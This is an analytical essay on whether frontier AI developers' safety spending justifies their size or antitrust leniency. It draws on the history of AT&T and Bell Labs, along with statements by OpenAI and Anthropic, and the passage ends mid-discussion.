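# AI safety research as an argument for large companies, and how regulators and antitrust enforcers can judge it

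## The argument and the officials who must judge it

Frontier developers, the best known of which are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. They also pay for safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what their makers intend, detect when they do not, and prevent dangerous misuse. They publish safety policies and ask governments for safety rules. Critics say all this also serves as an argument for large companies: if safety is expensive, perhaps only large, well-funded firms should build the technology, or officials should at least be lenient with the firms that pay for it. The Bell System, the former American telephone monopoly, once made a similar argument about its research arm, Bell Labs.

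A clear case came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for pacing, or deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable models. Amodei wanted governments to require every frontier developer to admit outside evaluators, and wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Such agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, so the plan needed the government's permission as well as its rules. The head of OpenAI also called for a slowdown, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. On September 15, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave his personal opinion of such requests without naming Anthropic. "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency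 from challenge," he said, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The Trump administration called the companies' bid "moat-digging", business slang for building a barrier against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### The four premises

The argument underlying the dispute is that responsible AI development needs resources only large firms have, and that this need justifies their size or some leniency toward them. It has four premises.

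1. Responsible development needs costly safety work.
2. Only large firms can pay for that work, or have the models to do it on.
3. Competition would erode the work.
4. The public shares in the results.

If safety work turned out to be cheap, a company would not need to be large to fund it. A newcomer could do the same work, and a rule requiring it would keep hardly anyone out. The premise about cost also fails, less obviously, if the work is expensive but does little to reduce danger. Critics use the term "safety-washing" for presenting work or promises as safety when they make nobody much safer.

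The premise about size involves both money and access, which call for different remedies. A university with a large grant still cannot study the inside of a model that its owner keeps closed. A government can fund outsiders who lack money and order companies to give them access if they lack that. Neither remedy requires favoring a large firm. Amodei's September plan partly addresses access by committing Anthropic to give evaluators such as METR, an independent testing group, access like an employee's. But evaluators mostly check a company's work, so their presence does not prove that outsiders could do the original research.

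If competition does not erode safety work, officials who shelter companies from it give up lower prices and new entrants without making AI any safer. Amodei holds that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and Dave Karpf (2026), a hostile reader of Amodei's essay, agrees without reservation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* But Amodei (2026) also gives a reason to doubt this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Almost without fail, Amodei writes, the other companies became more interested in that practice. In this account, competition promoted safety. The evidence is one executive's recollection of hiring, and Amodei says that the downward pressure is also real, so the question is which force is stronger for which safety practices. A practice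 that recruits can see probably survives competition better than a costly delay that nobody outside the company notices.

The premise about sharing matters because a company that keeps its results to itself is doing ordinary product development, which earns no special treatment. Amodei's theory is that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and the public does benefit when that happens. But this is in tension with the premise about size, because the more freely results are shared, the less a small firm needs its own research department. A defender can reply that somebody has to make the discoveries first, and that applying a published method to a new model may still take a great deal of computing power. That is a fair reply, but it is a better argument for funding safety research than for allowing only the companies that do the research to build models.

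### A strong form and a weak form

People who debate the defense of scale often have two different claims in mind. The strong form is that only large firms should build frontier models. The weak form is that officials should treat large firms leniently because they do safety research, for instance by allowing a merger, permitting an agreement between rivals, or choosing a milder remedy in a monopoly case. Firms' request for permission to slow down together is an example of the weak form.

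A defender of the strong form has to show that a small firm cannot develop a frontier model responsibly, even with published methods and outside help. The weak form can hold even if small firms do good safety work, but its defender has to show that leniency leads a company to do more or better safety work than it otherwise would. A company that would fund the research anyway, because customers avoid unreliable products, does not need leniency as an incentive.

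There is some evidence that Anthropic, at least, does not hold the strong form. In a statement on American AI leadership, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. He said that the bill exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption to protect startups. A company trying to shut out small firms would have had little reason to ask for it. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory testing for models above a threshold of computing power. A threshold of that kind applies regardless of the developer's revenue, so a young company with small revenue and a lot of rented hardware could have to test its models.

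Opponents of the strong form have argued nearly the opposite since at least 2023. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, described their view that AI is a general-purpose tool, so governments should help more people use it and should deal with harm by strengthening defenses where attackers might use it. If they are right, much of the useful safety spending should go to the people who defend hospitals, banks and power grids, and the size of the developer matters much less.

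### What a regulator asks and what an antitrust enforcer asks

A regulator writes or applies rules for what a developer must do before and after it releases a model. Amodei's June essay proposes regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test a model for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three), and the government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. The purpose of such a regulator's job is safety, but the regulator should also weigh a rule's harm to competition against the danger and keep that harm as low as possible.

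An antitrust enforcer is an authority that acts against monopolies, harmful mergers and agreements between rivals. In the United States, the Justice Department and the FTC share this work. They ask whether a company's conduct harms competition and leaves buyers with higher prices, worse products, slower innovation or fewer alternatives. If the company concedes the harm but argues that its conduct makes the public safer, the enforcer may have no authority to consider that argument. One unnamed antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took that view, saying that offsetting competitive harm with other kinds of benefit was beyond the agencies' remit and expertise. Another also opposed an exemption and preferred regulation in advance. The Chamber is a business lobby and its respondents are anonymous, so their answers carry less weight than a court's decision,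 but they describe the division of labor between enforcers and regulators well.

Ferguson took the same line in September, leaving AI policy to the president and speaking about entry and incumbency. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that a month earlier Ferguson had called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and had seen bigger risks in the chips, power and construction that the models depend on. To an enforcer with this view, a pact among the developers threatens the part of the industry where competition is working, while Amodei wants a pact because that competition is so fierce.

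The same statement can help a company with a regulator and hurt it with an antitrust enforcer. A company that tells a regulator "Competition is pushing us to cut corners" gives the regulator grounds for a rule that binds everyone. If it tells an enforcer the same thing, it comes close to admitting that it wants less competition. Regulators and enforcers also affect each other's work. If a law already requires every developer to test its models before release, developers have less need for a private agreement to do so. Even without such a law, they may need less permission than they ask for. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argued that policymakers already have the tools to relieve companies' fear of liability when they collaborate on safety. Three months later, however, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that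 antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Ferguson's charge is a version of an old one, regulatory capture, in which public rules or agencies come to benefit the industry they govern at the public's expense. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, traces the idea to the economist George Stigler. In Stigler's account, small, organized groups lobby the legislators who oversee their industry and win rules that suit them, while unorganized groups, including the founders of future companies, have no one to lobby for them.

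A rule can favor large firms without mentioning them. If a rule requires tests and paperwork that cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $20 million in revenue spends half. A large firm can therefore benefit from supporting a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its competitors relatively more. Economists call this tactic raising rivals' costs.

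Capture can happen without a conspiracy, even when everyone involved is sincere. Bruce Yandle, another economist, gave the best-known explanation, which takes its name from laws in the American South that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists gave the laws a respectable moral justification, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained customers because their legal competitors had to close. The R Street Institute applies this explanation to AI, with sincere safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers, although it grants that people inside an industry can share the advocates' concerns. It also argues that capture is especially likely in AI because the systems are so complex that lawmakers have to rely on the companies' expertise when they write the rules.

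This is suggestive evidence about AI at best. The institute argues that companies have an incentive to capture a regulator, which doesn't show that they have captured one. The theory also explains why a rule can attract two kinds of supporter but doesn't show whether the rule is good, a limit its users tend to overlook. For example, the bootleggers' profits from Sunday closing don't show whether it reduced drunkenness. Officials can still use the theory to decide what to check about a rule: who has to comply, who is exempt, who certifies the results, and how much it costs a newcomer.

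Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in August by saying that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" and that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down (Fortune, 2026). Anyone can check that claim against the text of the proposals. But slowing the leading companies doesn't necessarily put them at a disadvantage if their competitors have to slow down too.

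### What self-interest proves

Much of the criticism concerns motive. The full headline of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* describes Amodei's fears as ones that "conveniently crush his competition". Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the real reason for a slowdown could be financial, given how quickly Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money. Either suspicion could be correct, but neither bears on whether a future model could do the damage that Amodei describes. A manufacturer of fire sprinklers profits from a law that requires them, but one still has to look at fires to find out whether sprinklers work. Opponents of regulation, including investors in young AI companies, also have interests, so an official who disqualified every interested party would have few people left to consult.

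Ferguson's objection is better than a plain appeal to motive because it concerns the combination of rules and an exemption. When established companies agree to hold back, the usual check on them is a newcomer who does not, and rules that make entry expensive weaken that check. But a sincere slowdown would also need both the rules and the exemption. If the leaders slow down and nobody binds the newcomers, a newcomer overtakes them and the danger arrives anyway. Since a cartel would want both and an honest safety plan might also include both, officials have to examine the terms to tell which one they are judging.

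Self-interest does matter for testimony. When only the company can see the evidence, such as the cost of its safety work or the results of its internal tests, an official has good reason to discount its word and ask for something outsiders can check. Self-interest also matters in deciding who should be in charge. In a newsletter accompanying the longer article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf credits Amodei with being right about the race to the bottom, but argues that nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself and that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Noah (2026) similarly argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. An official can agree with both writers and still find that some of the four premises are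 true.

Officials have to test some parts of the argument before others. The Bell System is a good place to start, because its managers offered a comparable defense and the outcome is known. The AI companies' own statements come next, to establish which form of the argument they have made. Cost and size follow, because if a small laboratory can do the work, the rest of the defense hardly matters. Officials can then ask whether the work reduces danger and reaches the public. Competition comes last because its effect is the hardest to judge. It involves both the rules that might keep rivals out and the antitrust law that would govern an agreement among the established companies.

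## How the Bell telephone monopoly defended itself with Bell Labs

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) began in 1885 as a subsidiary of Alexander Graham Bell's telephone company, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*. It became the parent of the Bell System, which came to include 22 local telephone companies, a Long Lines department that carried calls between cities, the manufacturer Western Electric, and Bell Labs, which AT&T and Western Electric owned equally. Judge Harold Greene (1982), in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, put the system's 1980 revenue at more than $50 billion, almost 2 percent of the gross national product. The system employed over a million people, more than any other employer in the country except the federal government.

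### A monopoly in exchange for regulation

Bell's original patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies soon formed. Many towns had two companies whose lines did not connect, so a shop had to rent two telephones to take calls from all its customers. Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, argued that one connected system under public supervision would serve people better than several competing ones. He called this "universal service", and meant mainly that any subscriber could call any other. The phrase only later came to mean an affordable telephone in nearly every home.

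AT&T bought many independent telephone companies, which brought it into conflict with the Justice Department. In December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, a vice president of the company, wrote to the Attorney General offering to sell AT&T's stake in the telegraph company Western Union, let independents connect to its long-distance lines, and stop buying competing telephone companies unless regulators approved. The Kingsbury Commitment, as it became known, settled the government's antitrust complaint and left the company intact, but it did not grant AT&T a monopoly. State commissions controlled local rates, and from 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) supervised interstate service. In most places AT&T faced no competitor, and in return it accepted a duty to serve the public at prices that officials had to approve.

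Regulators usually set telephone prices to cover the company's costs plus a return on its investment, so customers paid for any cost the regulators accepted, including research. The local companies paid AT&T under license contracts for the use of its patents and technical work, and Greene found that these payments were the main source of money for AT&T's research and development. A charge that subscribers would hardly notice could raise a great deal. One percent of the Bell System's 1980 revenue was more than $500 million.

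Few companies had an income as reliable as that, and it let the managers of Bell Labs wait years for results. Physicists there invented the transistor in 1947. The next year Claude Shannon, a mathematician at the laboratory, published the theory of information that underlies digital communication. A company that needed a quick profit would have struggled to justify either project.

AT&T argued that competition would undo the whole arrangement. Suppose a call on a busy route costs 10 cents to carry and a call on a quiet rural route costs 30 cents, but regulators want the same price for both. If AT&T charges 20 cents, a competitor that serves only the busy route can charge 15 and still profit, leaving AT&T with the expensive customers. The company called this "creamskimming" and used it to justify keeping long-distance competitors off its network. Judge Greene was not persuaded. By the mid-1970s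 the FCC had clearly begun to promote competition, but AT&T kept following the older policy that suited it better. Greene remarked that the company's "self interest dovetailed neatly with its public interest argument". The trial did not settle who had been subsidizing whom. AT&T maintained that long-distance callers kept local service cheap, while the government's witnesses thought that local customers had been paying for low long-distance rates.

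### What the company claimed

When officials proposed to break up the Bell System or open its network to others, AT&T and its allies relied on three further arguments, about research, national security and harm to the network. It helps to consider them separately because each, if true, would justify something different.

Most of the benefit of basic research goes to people who did not pay for it, so a company under competitive pressure will do too little of it, and a monopoly with a secure income can do more. This argument supports giving Bell Labs steady funding. AT&T's witnesses also claimed that the researchers did so well because they worked closely with a manufacturer and with the people who ran the network, which is an argument for keeping all of them under one owner. One can accept either argument and reject the other. For example, a government that wanted basic research could fund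 a laboratory that had no telephone company attached.

National security was an argument for leaving the company intact, at least while it was doing important military work. Western Electric managed the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory for the government from 1949, Bell Labs helped design the Nike antiaircraft missile, and the armed forces relied on the telephone network.

AT&T argued that equipment from other manufacturers might harm the network, injuring repair workers or spoiling other people's calls. This argument alone justified only some control over what customers plugged in. But AT&T also made the broader claim that the company responsible for the system had to control every part of it, which helped protect Western Electric's position as the system's supplier.

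### The 1949 suit and the ghostwritten letter

On January 14, 1949, the government sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolizing telephone equipment. The Justice Department asked the court to make AT&T sell Western Electric, to make Western Electric give up its half of Bell Labs, and to make AT&T license its patents to all applicants on equal terms.

The court's file shows little activity over the next seven years, because most of what mattered happened outside the courtroom. Greene later recounted those events from a 1959 report by the House antitrust subcommittee. The subcommittee had reconstructed them from the files of AT&T, the Defense Department and the FCC, after the Justice Department refused to hand over its own.

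On February 28, 1952, during the Korean War, Bell Labs president Mervin Kelly met Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett to seek his help in persuading the Justice Department to suspend the case until the war was over. The same day, AT&T's counsel told the Attorney General that preparing for trial was pulling key executives of Bell Labs and Western Electric away from defense projects. Lovett put the request in writing three weeks later, but the Attorney General refused. According to the subcommittee, no one at the Defense Department, including Lovett, had independently looked into whether a trial would slow military production or whether the lawyers would need the people doing the military work.

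AT&T did better with the Eisenhower administration, which took office in January 1953. That June, the company's general counsel, T. B. Price, talked with the new Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, at a judicial conference in White Sulphur Springs, West Virginia. By Price's account, Brownell said that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case", and advised that AT&T could easily find some practices to give up without really hurting its business. Price was an interested party describing a private conversation, and his memorandum dates from March 1954, nine months later. The subcommittee still believed his account and accused Brownell of favoring the company.

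Around the same time, the Defense Department asked AT&T for a memorandum explaining why the department should care how the case ended. AT&T's staff wrote it as if it came from the department. A week later Charles Wilson, the new Secretary of Defense, signed a letter to Brownell that was identical to the memorandum except for two fairly minor changes. Wilson warned that separating Western Electric would "effectively disintegrate the coordinated organization" on which critical defense projects depended.

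The warning could be true even though AT&T wrote it. Bell engineers were doing important military work, and the Defense Department had asked for the memorandum. But the Attorney General had reason to trust the department's letter only because the department knew the work as a customer and had no share in AT&T's profits, and he was actually reading AT&T's opinion of its own case. Nobody without a stake in the outcome had examined whether Western Electric could do the same work under a different owner.

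When the Justice Department asked the FCC for its view on separating Western Electric from AT&T, the company's executives contacted each commissioner individually. The Commission eventually replied that it did not consider the separation essential.

On January 24, 1956, a judge in New Jersey approved a consent decree presented by the two sides, after a hearing whose transcript is six pages long. AT&T kept Western Electric and Bell Labs. In return, it had to stay out of every business except regulated communications, limit Western Electric to making the kinds of equipment the Bell System used, and license its patents to all applicants. Economists have since measured how the licensing requirement affected innovation. In 1974 Congress passed the Tunney Act, which requires judges to hear public comment and decide for themselves whether an antitrust settlement serves the public. Supporters of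 the bill cited the 1956 decree as an example of what had gone wrong.

### Hush-A-Phone, Carterfone and the end of the equipment ban

The network-harm argument was the easiest of the three to test, since it depended only on whether a device disturbed other people's calls. AT&T avoided the test for decades by forbidding customers to attach any equipment that the telephone company had not supplied. This ban had been in its tariff, the document in which a regulated company lists its prices and conditions, since 1911. The website History of Computer Communications notes that AT&T interpreted the ban to include even a plastic cover on the directory in a public telephone booth.

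The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its manufacturer had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. The telephone companies told sellers and users that the device broke the rules and that users could have their service cut off, and some distributors stopped selling it. The manufacturer complained to the FCC in December 1948. The Commission dismissed the complaint seven years later, more than four years after the final arguments.

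The commissioners conceded that the cup did no physical damage to the telephone system. They objected that when a speaker pressed it to the face for the greatest privacy, the listener heard a fainter and somewhat distorted voice, which they called a detriment to the public. A federal appeals court reversed them in November 1956. Judge David Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, pointed out that a caller could get the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which the telephone companies did not object to. In either case, only the two people on the line noticed. Bazelon held that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

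Bazelon also noticed that delay hurt AT&T's competitors. They had to wait for the FCC's permission to sell a device, while AT&T could sell its own until the FCC told it to stop, which he said "seems inherently unfair". Under such an arrangement, an established company gains from every year that officials spend deciding, whether or not its warning is sound.

After the ruling, the FCC told AT&T to allow any device that did no harm. AT&T's revised tariff still prohibited equipment that linked the telephone network to another communications system. This ban covered the Carterfone, a device made by Thomas Carter, an inventor in Dallas. The operator of a radio base station placed a telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle so that someone on a two-way radio could talk to someone on the telephone. Carter's company sold about 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966. Carter brought an antitrust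 suit, and the court sent the technical questions to the FCC.

There AT&T made its most general argument about the network. The telephone companies said they needed absolute control over the quality, installation and maintenance of every part of the system because they had to establish, run and improve it. They argued that if outsiders supplied some of the equipment, responsibility for making the system work would be divided, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete.

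Commissioner Nicholas Johnson (1968), in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, answered both points for the Commission. AT&T had not shown that it needed to ban harmless devices to look after the system. The company could stop customers from using devices that actually caused harm and set reasonable technical standards for the rest. It could revise those standards when it improved the network, and anyone whose equipment no longer met them would have to rebuild it or stop using it. The Commission struck down the prohibition and declared it unlawful from the beginning.

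That last step went further than the FCC's hearing examiner had. The examiner had excused the companies' past conduct, largely because they had not known that the Carterfone was harmless. Johnson called their ignorance irrelevant because they had banned the device without regard to its effects. A company could not claim to have acted out of caution if it had never tried to find out whether a competitor's product was dangerous.

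AT&T then changed its tariff to let customers attach their own equipment on certain conditions, but it still barred them from supplying the unit that controlled the network's signals, which handles functions such as dialing. Critics complained to the FCC that the ban assumed harm in advance, which the *Carterfone* decision had condemned. In *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), the Commission, over Johnson's dissent, dismissed their requests to stop the new rules but left them free to try again.

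Customers now had to connect outside equipment through a protective device supplied by the telephone company. AT&T's engineers said the device was needed to guard against four dangers: hazardous voltages, electrically unbalanced lines, signals that were too strong, and faulty control signals. These could cause anything from serious injuries to a little noise on the line. This was a respectable engineering opinion, and a National Academy of Sciences panel supported the need for such protection in 1970. But Greene heard evidence that AT&T required the device for equipment that almost certainly could not harm the network, supplied it late, and built it so elaborately that it cost too much. AT&T did not require it for identical equipment that it sold itself, and the device could not guard against all four dangers.

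State regulators shared AT&T's fears. In April 1973 their national association and 17 state commissions published a study of 1,523 cases in which customers' own equipment had caused problems, and concluded that such equipment had made telephone service worse. According to the History of Computer Communications, they had to ask for the data from AT&T, which hoped the *Carterfone* decision would be reversed. To judge whether outside equipment was worse than Bell's, a regulator would also have to know how many such devices were in use and how often Bell's own telephones failed.

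Certification was an alternative to both the ban and the protective device. A manufacturer would show that its equipment met published technical limits, and customers could then plug it straight into the network. According to Judge Greene, AT&T never pursued this seriously, although he thought the FCC deserved some of the blame for the delay. The question had come up in 1968, but the FCC did not ask for technical comments on its proposed standards until 1975. After it ordered certification in place of the protective device, the network kept working as before, and AT&T could not prove at trial that the change had done any actual harm.

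The damage AT&T had predicted did not appear after the FCC removed the restriction. Few disputes about safety and competition have had such a clear result. But the FCC replaced the restriction with standards, so the episode gives no reason to think that the network would have been safe without any rules.

### The 1974 suit and the breakup

On November 20, 1974, the Justice Department sued again, this time naming Bell Labs as a defendant alongside AT&T and Western Electric. The new suit covered long-distance service as well as equipment. MCI and other new long-distance companies could carry a call between two cities, but they needed local lines to reach the customers at each end, and AT&T owned nearly all of those lines. The government therefore asked the court to separate both the local companies and Western Electric from AT&T.

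The History of Computer Communications recounts that the company decided to attack the legality of the suit, delay it, and seek help from Congress. Its lawyers traced telephone regulation back to the Kingsbury Commitment and argued that the Justice Department had accepted AT&T's structure in the 1956 decree, and that the same issues were already before the FCC. In effect, they used the old bargain to argue that a regulated company should not have to answer to antitrust law too. But on the last day of 1975 the FCC told the court that it had no explicit power to change AT&T's corporate structure, and that it knew of no general reason why antitrust law should not apply. Greene, who later took over the case, rejected the company's argument every time it came up.

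The trial opened on January 15, 1981. By then the two sides had sorted the dispute into 82 episodes, many of them large enough to be antitrust cases on their own. The government called nearly 100 witnesses and AT&T about 250.

The Defense Department opposed a breakup, as it had in the 1950s, and wrote a study concluding that the military needed the Bell System to continue as a regulated monopoly that planned and ran the network nationally. AT&T offered the study as evidence against the government, arguing that it was an admission by the government. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1981), Greene examined how the study was produced. AT&T employees had not drafted it, but they had made suggestions at three or more meetings, supplied a box full of materials and given their opinions on the effects of various kinds of breakup. The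 department relied on them almost entirely for the technical parts, and nobody at the agency that prepared the study seemed able to check the figures.

Greene admitted the study anyway. The department had held the same view since at least 1956 and would have expressed it with or without AT&T's help. But he gave the study less weight than an independent one would have deserved. Greene thought AT&T had done nothing wrong by answering a request about a subject it knew well, and that the department was at fault. An agency that depends on a company for technical knowledge may be unable to provide a second opinion, even if it sincerely agrees with the company.

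The parties settled on January 8, 1982, a few weeks before the trial would have ended. AT&T agreed to give up its local companies, about two-thirds of its assets according to *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report* that August. It kept Long Lines, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and could now enter businesses that the 1956 decree had barred, above all computers. After receiving more than 600 public comments, Greene asked for several changes, including a ban on electronic publishing by AT&T that could end after seven years. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered the decree, *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), on August 24. On January 1, 1984, AT&T spun off the 22 local companies as seven regional ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Restructuring the U.S. Domestic Telephone Industry* (1984).

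The decree also addressed national security, but in a much more limited way than the Defense Department had wanted. It required the new local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The government could therefore reach them through one contact without there being a single national telephone company, but this did not restore the unified planning that the department valued.

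Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled that AT&T had broken the law, and the company admitted nothing. Judge Greene said only that some of the charges might be well founded. He was much blunter about regulation. Two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T had testified that the Commission had never been able to enforce the rules against it, because the Commission lacked money and staff and struggled to get information from the company. Greene concluded that the Bell System had been "neither effectively regulated nor fully subjected to true competition". If that is right, AT&T had enjoyed its side of the bargain for decades without the public getting much of what it was due in return.

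### How the research argument fared in court

Research was the most successful of the three defenses. Greene rejected an alternative plan, similar to the government's 1949 demand, that would have separated Western Electric and Bell Labs from AT&T. One reason was that AT&T would still have owned both the local and the long-distance lines, so it could still have obstructed its long-distance competitors. The other was that the separation might damage Bell Labs' future work. Greene saw "considerable merit" in AT&T's claim that Bell Labs owed part of its success to its links with a manufacturer and with companies that ran telephone service. The research argument did not prevent the breakup, but it influenced where the court would let the parties divide AT&T.

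Greene was less impressed by eminent witnesses' predictions of dire consequences for research if AT&T lost the local companies. After AT&T agreed to that separation, he observed that the predictions looked "vastly overrated". He expected Bell Labs to be fine because the local companies would still be the largest potential customers for Western Electric's equipment. They would now be free to buy from someone else, so the laboratory's engineers would have every reason to keep improving that equipment.

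This argument is good for telephone equipment but poor for basic science. The need to sell a better switch gives a company no reason to pay for research that may never lead to a product, which was the kind of research Bell Labs was most famous for.

Judge Greene did recognize that the breakup would change who paid for Bell Labs. While captive customers paid for it through their telephone bills, it had made sense to require AT&T to share the results, as the 1956 decree did through compulsory patent licensing. After the breakup, AT&T would have to pay for research as its competitors did, and Greene feared that it would spend less if it alone had to license everything it invented. So the licensing obligation ended along with the subsidy. Because the local companies had helped pay for the earlier work, AT&T offered them free use of its existing patents and any it received in the next five years.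 Until September 1987, it also had to give priority to research and development they needed.

### Bell Labs after 1984

Basic research at Bell Labs continued after the local companies left, although some of the staff moved to Bellcore, a new laboratory that the seven regional companies owned together. In 1985, Steven Chu and colleagues used lasers to cool atoms to within a fraction of a degree of absolute zero, and in 1986 Arthur Ashkin's group used a beam of light to hold microscopic particles. Both men later won Nobel Prizes for this research, though both projects grew out of work begun under the monopoly.

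Bell Labs' steep decline came later. In 1996 AT&T voluntarily split itself up and put most of Bell Labs into a new equipment company, Lucent Technologies. When the telecommunications boom collapsed, Lucent's annual revenue fell from about $38 billion in 1999 to less than $9 billion in 2003. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. In 2008 the journal *Nature* reported that only four scientists were left in the fundamental physics department at Bell Labs' headquarters in Murray Hill, New Jersey, and that the company was giving up basic physics.

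People still disagree about why Bell Labs declined. Those who blame the breakup say that only a monopoly could have afforded the old Bell Labs. Once AT&T had to compete on price, they argue, spending on pure science came out of its profits, and managers were bound to cut it eventually. The obvious objection is that Lucent was created twelve years after the breakup, and that the physics department shrank to almost nothing only when Lucent's business collapsed. On this view, AT&T's later decisions and a stock market bubble did more damage than Greene's decree.

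A third explanation is that large American companies were losing interest in basic science anyway. The Justice Department dropped a long-running monopoly case against IBM the same day it settled with AT&T. IBM stayed intact but still cut back its research in the early 1990s after heavy losses. *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), by the economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, found that publications by company scientists declined in a range of industries between 1980 and 2006.

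These explanations are compatible, and the breakup probably did matter. It took away income that did not depend on whether the research made money, and neither AT&T's competitors nor the government replaced it. But IBM and others also cut their basic research, and an intact Bell System might well have done the same if its managers had come to see less value in it. AT&T had paid for physics because its executives wanted to and its regulators let them pass the cost on to customers, not because the regulated-monopoly bargain required it.

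## What AI companies have said about safety and size

Frontier developers have been less direct than AT&T, which told regulators and courts that the Bell System had to remain whole. They have said that the most capable models take enormous resources to build and that careful people should build them, but usually in different documents and for different purposes. Critics then combine the two claims. Many of the best-known statements fit neither the strong form of the argument, that only large firms should build frontier models, nor the weak form, that officials should be lenient.

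### OpenAI's Charter and its case for raising billions

OpenAI started in late 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders planned to raise $100 million. By OpenAI's account, they realized in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. The company published this account in 2024, when Elon Musk, an early donor, was suing it for abandoning its original purpose, so it had a motive to make the search for capital look unavoidable. The estimate was still sound. The commentator Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had raised $141 billion by October 2026.

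In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it expected to need "substantial resources" to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal with AGI's effects on society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Jack Clark (2018), then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, included the Charter in testimony to a House committee that month. The Charter's arguments are reasons for OpenAI to grow, but they fall short of the strong form because they are not reasons to stop a small company from building AGI.

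Another passage comes closer to the weak form because it uses the same reasoning, although OpenAI was not yet asking officials for anything. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. A company intent on protecting its position would be unlikely to make this promise. But if two leading developers joined forces this way, customers would have one fewer competitor to choose from, and an antitrust enforcer might have to decide whether safety excused the loss.

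Eleven months later OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. It said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. To reconcile this with its mission, OpenAI limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, which kept control of the company. In keeping with the Charter's promise, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organization, even if investors got nothing.

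OpenAI wanted this money to build AGI, and safety research was only part of that work. Safety was one of three areas at the company of about 100 people, alongside capabilities and policy, and OpenAI didn't say how much it cost. The announcement is therefore good evidence that frontier models are expensive, but it doesn't help much in estimating the cost of making them safe. OpenAI also removed the limit on investors' returns in a restructuring completed in October 2025, though the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board. Because a company can change its structure in this way, an official who hears that the structure makes the company trustworthy should ask who has the power to change it.

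OpenAI also predicted in the Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called this fear "a misplaced worry". When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the model's size and training methods secret, citing competition and safety. Because both reasons favored secrecy, outsiders could not tell how much each one mattered.

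### Anthropic's case for a careful company at the frontier

Fortune reported that seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products. Anthropic's standard explanation for building a technology its founders feared appears in Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company calls its choice "a calculated bet" and argues that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

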